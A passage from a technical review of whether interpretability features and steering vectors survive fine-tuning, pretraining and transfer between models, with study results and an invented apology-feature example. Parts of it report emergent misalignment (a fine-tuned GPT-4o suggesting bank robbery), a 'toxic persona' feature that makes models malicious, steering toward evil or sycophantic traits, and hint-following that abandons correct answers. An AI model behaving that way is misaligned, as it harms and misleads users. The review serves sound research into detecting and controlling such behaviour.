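Giving the two models more freedom can cause the opposite mistake, making features unique to one model look shared. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaces each single strength with a small block of numbers. In its tests, the crosscoder often put two unrelated features, one unique to each model, into the same block, and each decoder used its own part of the block. A researcher who compared the decoders' total lengths would mistake that block for a shared feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes in its survey of these methods that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the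 dictionary was trained.

### Does fine-tuning create features or reuse them?

Fine-tuning appears to reuse far more features than it creates. In the better of the two Gemma crosscoders, 134 of 73,728 features were chat-only, or fewer than 1 in 500, and further training on medicine or reasoning added none that met the cutoff. In their review, Chen and colleagues also conclude that older studies of the internal mechanisms of fine-tuned models mostly found reuse of what pretraining had built. The feature drift result from frozen dictionaries is also consistent with reuse.

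However, a count weights every feature equally, and a few features can matter a lot. The upper half of Minder and colleagues' high-Δ features, about 2% of the dictionary, closed half of the gap between base and chat predictions on the early tokens. These features may explain more about why a chat model refuses a request than the 62,373 shared ones do.

A shared feature can also have different directions in the base and chat models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which is the more reliable method for finding new features. Neither figure has a seed baseline. Both may also be too high, because Minder and colleagues started each feature with the same vector for both models, and the vectors of a feature that rarely fires may not have been trained enough to move apart.

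Kassem and colleagues have the most direct evidence for reuse, because they steered the *base* model with features that looked specific to fine-tuning. The base model correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the false claim when they added one such feature's vector to its activations. A feature from the models trained on harmful advice likewise made the original models misbehave. Kassem and colleagues conclude that in those cases the ability already existed but was normally inactive.

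This shows that the base model's later layers respond to the vector, but not that its earlier layers ever produce it. Fine-tuning may have left the later layers almost unchanged and trained the earlier ones to produce the vector. In that case, only the later layers' response to it would be reused from the base model. The carry-over was weaker for the model that acquired a liking for cats. Steering its base model produced talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but no particular preference for cats.

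*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that the answer also depends on the position in the text. It trains linear probes, simple classifiers that each use one direction, on a base model or its fine-tuned version and tests them on the other. On the tokens of the text itself, the probes worked almost as well on the other version at every depth. At the position from which the model gives its answer, fine-tuning had reorganised the representation. This fits the Gemma results, where many of the chat-only features fired on the template tokens around a message. A feature for the topic of a text is therefore safer to reuse than one that fires just before the model answers.

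## Does a feature still do the same thing after fine-tuning?

After fine-tuning, a feature can keep its vector and fire on the same texts but affect the output differently, as in the earlier example of the assistant trained never to apologise. This happens because later layers respond to the vector differently.

Fine-tuning can reverse a feature's effect on a unit in a later layer without changing the feature's decoder vector, v, or its strength, z. The unit multiplies the activations by a list of weights, u, and adds up the products, so the feature contributes z(u · v). If v = (1, 0), z = 4 and u = (0.5, 0.2), the feature contributes 2. If fine-tuning changes u to (−0.25, 0.2), the feature contributes −1.

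### Steering both versions

Researchers measure a feature's effect by steering. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which applies feature dictionaries to practical tasks, describes the usual form:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. A negative α weakens the feature. The model then continues from h′ as usual.

To test whether fine-tuning changed a feature's effect, a researcher adds the same vector to both versions of the model and compares how much the output changes in each. The result can depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose that adding the apology vector raises the probability of "sorry" from 1% to 10% in the base model and from 50% to 92% in the chat model. The increases are 9 and 42 percentage points, but the odds of "sorry" grow about elevenfold in both models. The vector may therefore have the same effect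 in both, even though the starting probabilities differ.

### Entity tracking: the same parts doing the same job

An early study of this question looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rather than dictionary features. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 7B and three fine-tuned versions sentences such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q". Each input described seven boxes, and the researchers asked what one of them contained.

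In Llama 7B, 72 attention heads could do the task without the others. Replacing the output of every other head with its average left accuracy unchanged at 66%. The same 72 heads preserved 97% of the full model's accuracy in a version trained on conversations, and 89% and 88% in two versions trained on arithmetic. Random sets of heads scored almost zero.

The arithmetic versions were better at the task, with an accuracy of 82%. To find out why, Prakash and colleagues ran an arithmetic version and Llama 7B on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads into Llama. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer raised Llama to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but those heads act directly on the output, so this tests little of Llama's later processing. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass along the position of the right object is a better test. It also raised Llama's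 accuracy substantially, so the base model could use signals that a fine-tuned model had produced. This is good evidence that effects can survive fine-tuning, though it covers only one simple task that the base model could already do fairly well.

### Backtracking: a shared direction with different effects

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, often backtrack by writing "Wait", dropping a line of thought and trying another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had already steered this behaviour with vectors taken from the reasoning models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the base model also has such a vector.

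Ward and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model made from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. They then ran both models on these solutions. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations at the tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each backtracking sentence, and subtracted the average over the full solutions.

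The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. Both made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. The base model never backtracked with either vector added.

The direction was therefore similar in the two models, but its effect was different. Although the base-derived direction makes the reasoning model backtrack, it was active across much of that model's text and didn't clearly coincide with backtracking, so "backtracking" would be a poor label for it even there. Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents something more abstract, which only the reasoning model uses as a cue to reconsider.

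Their measure is crude because it just counts occurrences of two words. They judged about 83% of the sentences it picked out to be real backtracking. GPT-4o classified only 63% as backtracking without steering, and 48% at a steering strength of 12. A base model could also reconsider an answer without writing "wait", so the zero is stronger evidence about the model's words than about its reasoning.

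The base model's failure may also depend on how the reasoning model learned to reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) optimised vectors directly for their effect in a base model, instead of taking averages. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text. Wherever the reasoning model's next token would differ, the hybrid uses a small dictionary to identify the current kind of reasoning step and adds the matching vector to the base model.

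On mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. The reasoning model in Ward and colleagues' study was also trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

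The contrast also held between models of the same size. But the reasoning model still determines where to intervene, and some of its skill may lie in that choice. Venhoff and colleagues fitted new vectors for every pair of models, so their results show what the base model can be made to do, but not whether one vector has the same effect before and after training.

### Persona features: steering up in one model and down in another

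The best-known case with real dictionary features is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

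Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary, which has 2.1 million features, on the GPT-4o *base* model. They applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, so the features had to survive two rounds of training. They selected features in several steps:

- They ran the original chat model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test questions, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
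- They steered the original chat model with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that made it most malicious.
- They raised the strength of each as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%, and settled on ten features.

The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. On pretraining text, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In conversations with the chat model, it fires on attempts to make the model play a character without rules. These uses are similar enough to suggest that the feature kept its meaning after chat training, but the two kinds of text differ too much for a strict comparison.

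Adding the feature's vector made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions less malicious. This shows that the feature has a causal role in both, but the interventions differed because subtracting the vector can't make a well-behaved model much better behaved. The selection also favoured features that steer the original model, so we can't use the ten to estimate how often features in general keep their effect.

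*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on persona vectors, points out that fine-tuning is the same as steering if it only adds a fixed multiple of a vector to every activation. This suggests a stricter test. Adding that amount to the original model should reproduce the fine-tuned one, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model should restore the original. The toxic persona feature can't fully explain the effects of fine-tuning in this way. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, and no misaligned version of the model showed the same pattern of misbehaviour as steering with any single feature.

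A given level of feature activation also doesn't correspond to a given amount of misbehaviour. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active but the misalignment score was still zero, which makes the feature a useful early warning. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice. Malicious answers fell to 0.5%, but the feature's activation stayed above its original level.

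### Persona vectors: a weaker effect after post-training

Persona vectors come from prompts instead of a dictionary. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and take the difference between the average activations. According to *Where is the Mind?*, these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector during fine-tuning prevents the unwanted change, because training no longer has to shift the model in that direction.

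However, movement along a vector can predict a fine-tuned model's behavior well even if fine-tuning changes the vector's effect. If a given movement along the "evil" vector produced half as much evil in every fine-tuned model as in the original, the size of the movement would still predict perfectly which models became most evil.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, come closer to measuring the effect itself. They took vectors from the base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and added them to both the base model and the final chat version. A language model scored each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points steering added, including the result when the chat model's own vector steers it:

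| Trait | Base vector in base model | Base vector in chat model | Chat vector in chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16.5 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 16.2 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 38.1 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 5.3 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

Every base vector still pushed the chat model towards the right trait, but the effect was smaller in all four cases. The last column shows that the chat model responded well to its own vectors, which suggests that the best direction for each trait has also moved. This casts doubt on Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that post-training "only tunes its volume".

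The effect sizes should be interpreted with some caution. For impoliteness, the base vector was added at a different layer and a higher strength in the chat model than in the base model. The sycophancy and humour comparisons used the same layer and relative strength, but the base model still continued sentences about a man called Alex, while the chat model answered in its chat format. The measurements also fluctuate. The model's own impoliteness vector added only 2.5 points after the first stage of post-training and 17.8 after the next.

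Vectors with similar effects can also point in different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made three "evil" vectors for the base model, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but when used to steer dialogues, the vectors added 21.5, 18.8 and 25.5 points.

### Moving vectors both ways

If fine-tuning keeps the base model's mechanisms and adds to them, base vectors should work in the fine-tuned model better than the reverse. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, have results that fit this. They froze a model, inserted one vector at every layer and trained only the vectors, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Then they moved the vectors to a sibling model. A score of 1 means that the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means that they didn't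 help:

| Model family | Base vectors in instruct model | Instruct vectors in base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

An effect can even reverse. Vectors from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B made the instruct version worse, with a score of −0.34. Some of the successful transfers may be shallow, however. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of that mathematics model, it mainly made answers start with the word "To". Adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement.

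*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies how models give up a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". At one early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between a version fine-tuned on example answers and the base model. They then added this difference, rather than a feature, to the base model's activations. This made the base model follow the hint on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

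The later layers of the base model could therefore already turn this signal into hint-following. Gupta and colleagues found further support for this when they copied the base model's weights for the most important attention heads into fine-tuned models and hint-following barely changed. But the added vector also reduced accuracy, so it didn't fully reproduce the fine-tuned model. Without any hint, the steered base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

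### What else can change a steering result?

Adding the same vector to a model's activations could have less effect after fine-tuning simply because the activations are longer. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 to activations of length 100 in the base model and 200 in the chat model. Many models rescale their activations before each layer, so the vector makes up about half as large a share of the next layer's input in the chat model.

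Whether activations grow seems to depend on the model and the measure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger signals between model components after reinforcement learning in three model families. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activation in Qwen2.5 7B rose only from 13,248 to 13,312 with instruction tuning. The largest activation is a poor guide to the typical length, so researchers have to measure the typical length in each version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this and set the strength as a fraction of that length.

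*Steering strength.* Ward and colleagues' vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so testing only one low strength would have made the two models look alike. Features also differ in how much steering they need. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the arrangement of neighbouring features in the dictionary partly predicts this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. Choosing the strength separately for each model can hide a change. If a feature needs a strength of 0.3 in the base model and 0.6 in the chat model to produce the same behaviour, its effect has weakened, but reporting only the best result for each model would show no difference. Comparing the models over a range of strengths avoids both mistakes.

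*Effects of any large push.* In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average. Random directions of equal length did almost nothing, and the same was true of directions chosen to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. Random directions sometimes do have an effect, though. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one of them lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. Ward and colleagues found that random noise made their reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though the increase was much smaller than with their vector.

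Researchers comparing a feature before and after fine-tuning have to test random directions in both versions of the model, because fine-tuning may change how easily the model is disturbed. Suppose a feature raises the score for a behaviour by 20 points in each version, but random directions raise it by 2 in the base model and 15 in the chat model. The effect specific to the feature has then fallen from 18 points to 5.

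*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested steering vectors on questions with lettered answers. Their average effect, in standardised units, was 4.94 with the original letters, zero with the letters reversed, and 5.49 when the model gave the answer directly. The vectors had apparently promoted a letter as well as a behaviour, and the two effects cancelled out when the letters were reversed. If fine-tuning changes how a model uses answer letters, the same vector can appear to gain or lose its effect on the behaviour.

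The prompt format can mislead in the same way. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models could barely answer questions in chat format, which left few correct answers for a hint to overturn. In that format, fine-tuning seemed to make four models more likely to follow hints. When both the base and fine-tuned versions were given plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

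## Can features be matched between training checkpoints and between model families?

Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system and may have different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is meaningless or impossible to calculate. Checkpoints from a single training run do share coordinates, but a feature's direction can rotate so much during early pretraining that cosine similarity is little help in matching it.

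### Matching without shared coordinates

One solution is to match features by when they activate. The researcher runs both models on the same texts, records how strongly each feature activates on every token, and pairs features whose activations are highly correlated. Both models need to split text into the same tokens, or the recorded activations won't line up.

The other solution is to learn a map that translates one model's activations into the other's. The map has to be flexible enough to undo any rotation or stretching, but a flexible map also finds agreement where there is none. Suppose a researcher uses linear regression to predict a feature's strength in model B from model A's activations. If the two are completely unrelated, the regression will still explain, on average, this share of the variation:

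p / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of texts and p is the number of coordinates the map can use. With 1,001 texts, 10 coordinates explain 1% of the variation by chance, 500 explain 50%, and 1,000 explain all of it.

Researchers can expose this kind of false agreement by testing the map on new texts or by running a shuffled control, in which they randomly reassign B's values to the texts and fit the map again. If the map scores almost as well on the shuffled data as on the real data, the original score is not evidence that the models agree.

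### One small model, fine-tuned and merged

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) matched features across four tiny models by comparing their activations. They trained a one-layer model on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on short stories, and merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They learned a separate dictionary of 16,384 features for each model. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations on 3 million tokens correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the next model.

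Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. Horn and Elliott traced 1,210 of the merged model's features back to the fine-tuned models. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning. Many of the features that survived from the base model through the Lua model to the merged model were generic, and about 20% tracked punctuation.

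A feature for assigning a value to a variable persisted in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. A feature for "except", which Python uses to handle errors, didn't persist after training on Lua. Its closest match in the Lua-trained model had a correlation of 0.41 and was much more active on other tokens.

The low 6% figure doesn't show how much the model's features changed, because Horn and Elliott don't report how many would have matched between two dictionaries for the base model. They trained each dictionary on only 15 million tokens, and used a different mixture of text for each model. The seed studies found that dictionaries trained on so little data can match poorly even when the model is the same, so a missing match may come from the dictionaries rather than from a change in the model. The features that did match are better evidence, because a correlation above 0.8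 between separately trained dictionaries is unlikely to be an accident.

### When features appear, turn and settle

Most studies of features during pretraining use the Pythia models, which each have 154 public checkpoints covering 143,000 training steps. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of these checkpoints for Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. The study took the length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint as a sign of how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. To check this, it trained simple classifiers to detect from each checkpoint's activations when a feature fires. The classifiers made fewer errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and vector length.

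Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Before that, the model was mainly learning how common each token and each pair of tokens is. Simple features tended to form first. Features that respond to the preceding token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The project *sparse features through time*, which matched separate dictionaries for Pythia 70M, also found that simpler features formed earlier.

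Around step 1,000, most features rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Many of them barely existed before then, so part of this rotation may only be a meaningful direction replacing a near-zero vector. Afterwards they rotated more slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000. Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is nearly the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are from that step or later.

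A crosscoder can't show whether a feature's firing changed over the same period, because it gives each feature one strength for all checkpoints. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate dictionary for each of seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They matched features from one checkpoint to the next if their strengths correlated at 0.5 or higher, and focused on those that stayed matched through at least four of the six checkpoints after the first. Pythia 160M had 51 such features, out of 2,408 active at the end of training, and Pythia 410M had 49.

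By step 1,000, 73% of these persistent features were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. They already fired on much the same tokens as they would at the end of training, but their decoder vectors were almost unrelated to the final ones and kept changing direction for most of the remaining steps.

Stecher and colleagues also put the decoder vectors from step 1,000 back into the smaller model's final dictionary. This raised the prediction loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90-nat increase from removing the persistent features. An old direction can therefore be useless even if the feature still responds to the same text.

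They predict that fine-tuning will also rotate the directions of persistent features without changing what activates those features, but they haven't tested this. The crosscoder results for chat models suggest that any such rotation would usually be much smaller than the one in early pretraining.

Stecher and colleagues chose these features because their firing stayed matched, which explains some of the stability in firing. They also trained each dictionary very lightly, on well under a million tokens. Noise from separate training could lower the similarity of the directions, but it can't easily explain why that similarity rose steadily at later checkpoints.

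The smaller model relied on the persistent features that were harder to label. Removing the 32 persistent features with clear labels had no measurable effect on its predictions. Removing the other 19, which mostly responded to things like broken characters and markup, raised the loss by about 0.91 nats, though this estimate is very uncertain.

A dictionary can also lose nearly all its features while the model keeps improving. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss continued to fall. Training the final dictionary on ten times as much data hardly changed the result. Stecher and colleagues trace the collapse to the activations, which had become concentrated in about 13 dimensions. A drop in the number of active features therefore may not mean that the model has lost concepts.

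### The same number, or the same score, with different features

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features by retraining one dictionary through a series of checkpoints, starting each round from the previous result. In a sample of 256 features from Pythia 410M, some responded to the same token throughout, and others began as noise and came to fire on related words. A third group shifted from one token to another, or to a broader concept. So a feature's label can become wrong even though its number stays the same through retraining. The team also found that feature directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had formed, and became fully stable only late in training.

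Using the final dictionary for every checkpoint avoids this renumbering problem, but that dictionary may not fit early checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the matrix that turns Pythia 160M's last activations into scores for the next token. A dictionary trained on the final version of this matrix failed to reconstruct the early versions.

Features can also change while a model's test results stay the same. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Pythia 1B's accuracy on questions about subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. It then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features behind the answers kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the influential features included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". By the end, they included features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs.

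The paper tracks individual features by estimating how much removing each one would affect the answers at three checkpoints, then calculating each checkpoint's share of the total effect. A feature for "man" had shares of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. Its contribution to the task almost disappeared and then came back, although accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints. A stable benchmark score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that individual features still have the same effect.

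### Do different models have similar feature spaces?

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features from separately trained models. They paired each feature in one model's dictionary with the feature in the other's whose activations had the highest correlation with its own, then measured whether the paired decoder vectors were arranged similarly in the two models.

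They used two measures that don't require shared coordinates. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, then finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between the two sets. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of features in each model and checks whether the two lists rank the pairs similarly. If "apology" is closer to "regret" than to "Python code" in one model, the RSA score is higher when the same is true in the other.

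For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the low RSA score means that the distances between features agree only weakly between the two models. Middle layers were generally more similar than early and late layers, and the first layer was never distinguishable from chance.

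These scores describe a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to text such as punctuation or spaces, pairs that shared no top token, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually only 10% to 30% of pairs remained. For one late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 7%, and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

They also applied a stricter control, shuffling the pairs within a single topic. Comparing Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M gave these SVCCA scores:

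| Topic | Features | Paired by firing | Shuffled within topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The similarity depends on pairing features correctly even within a topic, so it reflects more than both models keeping emotions in one region and countries in another. The shuffled scores are higher for the smaller groups because a flexible measure fits a few points more easily than many, so the score of 0.83 for emotions is not directly comparable with the 0.59 for time. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the 21 country features scored 0.39, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a gap that chance could plausibly explain.

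Another control replaced one of the models with a version of Pythia 70M that had mostly random weights. Dictionaries can find features even in such a model, because some patterns come from the text itself. But the random model's feature space had little in common with the trained model's, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. So the similarity between trained models probably reflects something they learned.

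The scores also depend heavily on the quality of the dictionaries. Two dictionaries lightly trained with different seeds for the same Pythia 70M model had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at matching layers, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Two dictionaries for a one-layer story-writing model scored 0.94. A low score between two models may therefore come from poor dictionaries.

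All these pairs share a tokenizer, and most are closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma, so they are weak evidence about models from different developers. Researchers have compared those with crosscoders instead.

### Why similar geometry doesn't carry a label across

Suppose that two models both place four texts at the corners of a square:

- Formal apology: (1, 1)
- Informal apology: (1, −1)
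- Formal refusal: (−1, 1)
- Informal refusal: (−1, −1)

Model A's dictionary has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first has a strength of 1 on both apologies and 0 on both refusals, so "apology" is a good label for it. Model B's dictionary has features along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first has a strength of about 1.4 on the formal apology and 0 on the other three texts. The geometry is identical, because the texts are arranged the same way in both models and the features are at right angles in both dictionaries. But someone who copied the label "apology" to model B's first feature and used it to find apologies would miss the informal one.

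The correlation between these two features over the four texts is 0.58, which would count as a match under Stecher and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 but not under Horn and Elliott's threshold of 0.8.

Individual features can also match without similar geometry. Lan and colleagues note that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could still have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Matching activations and similar geometry are separate findings, and a feature's label depends on what that feature fires on.

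The same distinction applies to a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as models get larger and better, their representations converge, even between vision and language models. The evidence comes from comparing how models arrange the same inputs, such as whether two pictures that are close together in one model have captions that are close together in another.

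Gröger and colleagues re-examined this evidence in 2026, calibrating the similarity measures against the scores expected by chance. The global similarity largely disappeared, but local agreement remained, meaning that inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another.

Local agreement is more useful for matching features, since a feature often fires on a cluster of similar texts. If an apology's nearest neighbours are other apologies in both models, each model has some information that sets apologies apart. But even if the models agree perfectly about neighbours, one dictionary might cover the cluster with a single feature while the other splits it into formal and informal apologies or merges it with expressions of regret.

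### Translating a dictionary from one model to another

Chen and colleagues tested a more direct way to transfer features between models. They learned a pair of maps, one in each direction, between the residual streams of a small and a large model from the same family. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. They trained the maps to produce activations close to the other model's real ones and to undo each other.

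To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, they translate an activation down, apply the dictionary, and translate the result back up. Because the maps are so simple, they can be absorbed into the dictionary's own weights. If M_down and M_up are the two matrices, the new encoder and decoder are

W_enc′ = W_enc M_down

W_dec′ = M_up W_dec

For example, if the large model were the small one rotated by 90 degrees, M_up would turn an apology vector of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The translated dictionary keeps the original numbering, but the original labels may not still apply.

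Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, translating the activations, and finishing with the later layers of the other. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
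| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

They describe the combined models' predictions as close to those of the originals. That description fits GPT-2 well, where going from small to medium gave predictions almost as good as the small model's alone. It fits Gemma less well, where going from 2B to 9B gave clearly worse predictions than either model alone.

The translated dictionaries were better than random but much worse than ones trained on the large model. For Gemma, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.21 on the 2B model to 0.42 on the 9B model. One reason is that the 2B model has only 2,304 dimensions, so the translated feature vectors can cover at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584, however good the map is. The translated dictionaries were more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia, training that started from a translated dictionary reached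 a high level of reconstruction with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch.

These figures are averages, and results can vary widely between directions, even for concepts of the same kind. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular European language and used the same map to translate them all to Gemma 2 9B. The translated vectors worked about as well as the 9B model's own for some languages, but hardly worked at all for others.

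Classifiers are an easier test to pass. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on features of Pythia 70M and used the map to apply them to Pythia 160M without retraining. The results were much better than chance on most of the eight datasets. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers based on dictionary features also transferred from Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. But a classifier that combines 20 features can still work if several of them have changed, because the others may carry the same information. Its accuracy is evidence that the features remain useful as a group, but a researcher who wants to reuse one feature's label has to test that feature separately.

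A learned map also needs a control for how much the map itself contributes. A researcher could fit the same kind of map between an untrained model and the large one, then transfer the classifiers in the same way. If the classifiers did nearly as well, much of their success would come from the text and the map, not from features the two trained models share.

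## How can one test a feature before relying on it in an updated model?

Suppose a company uses an "apology" feature to find apologies in customer conversations, and has just fine-tuned the model that reads them. To check whether the feature still works, the company can follow a seven-step procedure that takes most of its logic from the psychologists' invariance tests and its controls from interpretability research. Each step has a precedent in one of the two fields, but no published study appears to have carried out all seven on one feature.

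### The seven steps

1. Define the construct and have people label texts for it without seeing when the feature fires. "The writer apologises" is a usable definition if it also settles borderline cases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The texts without apologies should include hard negatives, such as "sorry for your loss" and "better safe than sorry".

2. Run the same texts through both versions of the model, in the same format. For each text, record whether the feature fires and how high its score was before the threshold. The texts have to be fixed in advance, because the two versions would write different answers.

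3. Measure how much the results change when nothing important has happened. One control is to fine-tune the original model for equally long on ordinary text. Dictionaries trained with other random seeds show whether the feature reappears at all. If it rarely does, it is a poor choice even if it passes the other steps.

4. Put both versions on one scale, using features that other evidence suggests are unchanged (anchors) or a method that doesn't need any.

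5. Compare firing on texts with the same label, then direction, then effect. For direction, take the average activation on texts with apologies, subtract the average on texts without, and calculate the cosine similarity of the results for the two versions. This doesn't require a new dictionary.

6. Judge each difference by its size, against a margin chosen before seeing the results. Anyone who tests many features also has to allow for false alarms. Testing 16,384 unchanged features at the usual 5% level would flag about 819 of them by chance.

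7. Decide whether to keep the feature, relabel it, retrain the dictionary or drop the feature.

### An apology feature before and after

The company collects 500 texts with apologies and 500 without. These invented figures show how many of them make the feature fire, and its precision, which is the share of those texts that really contain an apology:

| Model version | Texts with an apology | Texts without | Precision |
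|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 450 | 10 | 0.98 |
| After the control fine-tune | 451 | 15 | 0.97 |
| After the real fine-tune | 455 | 90 | 0.83 |

The feature fires on 460 texts before the real fine-tune and 545 after it, an increase of 18%. Both counts come from the same set of texts, so apologies did not become more common, and 80 of the 85 additional firings are on texts without an apology. Someone who looked only at the totals could mistake the increase for an 18% rise in apologies.

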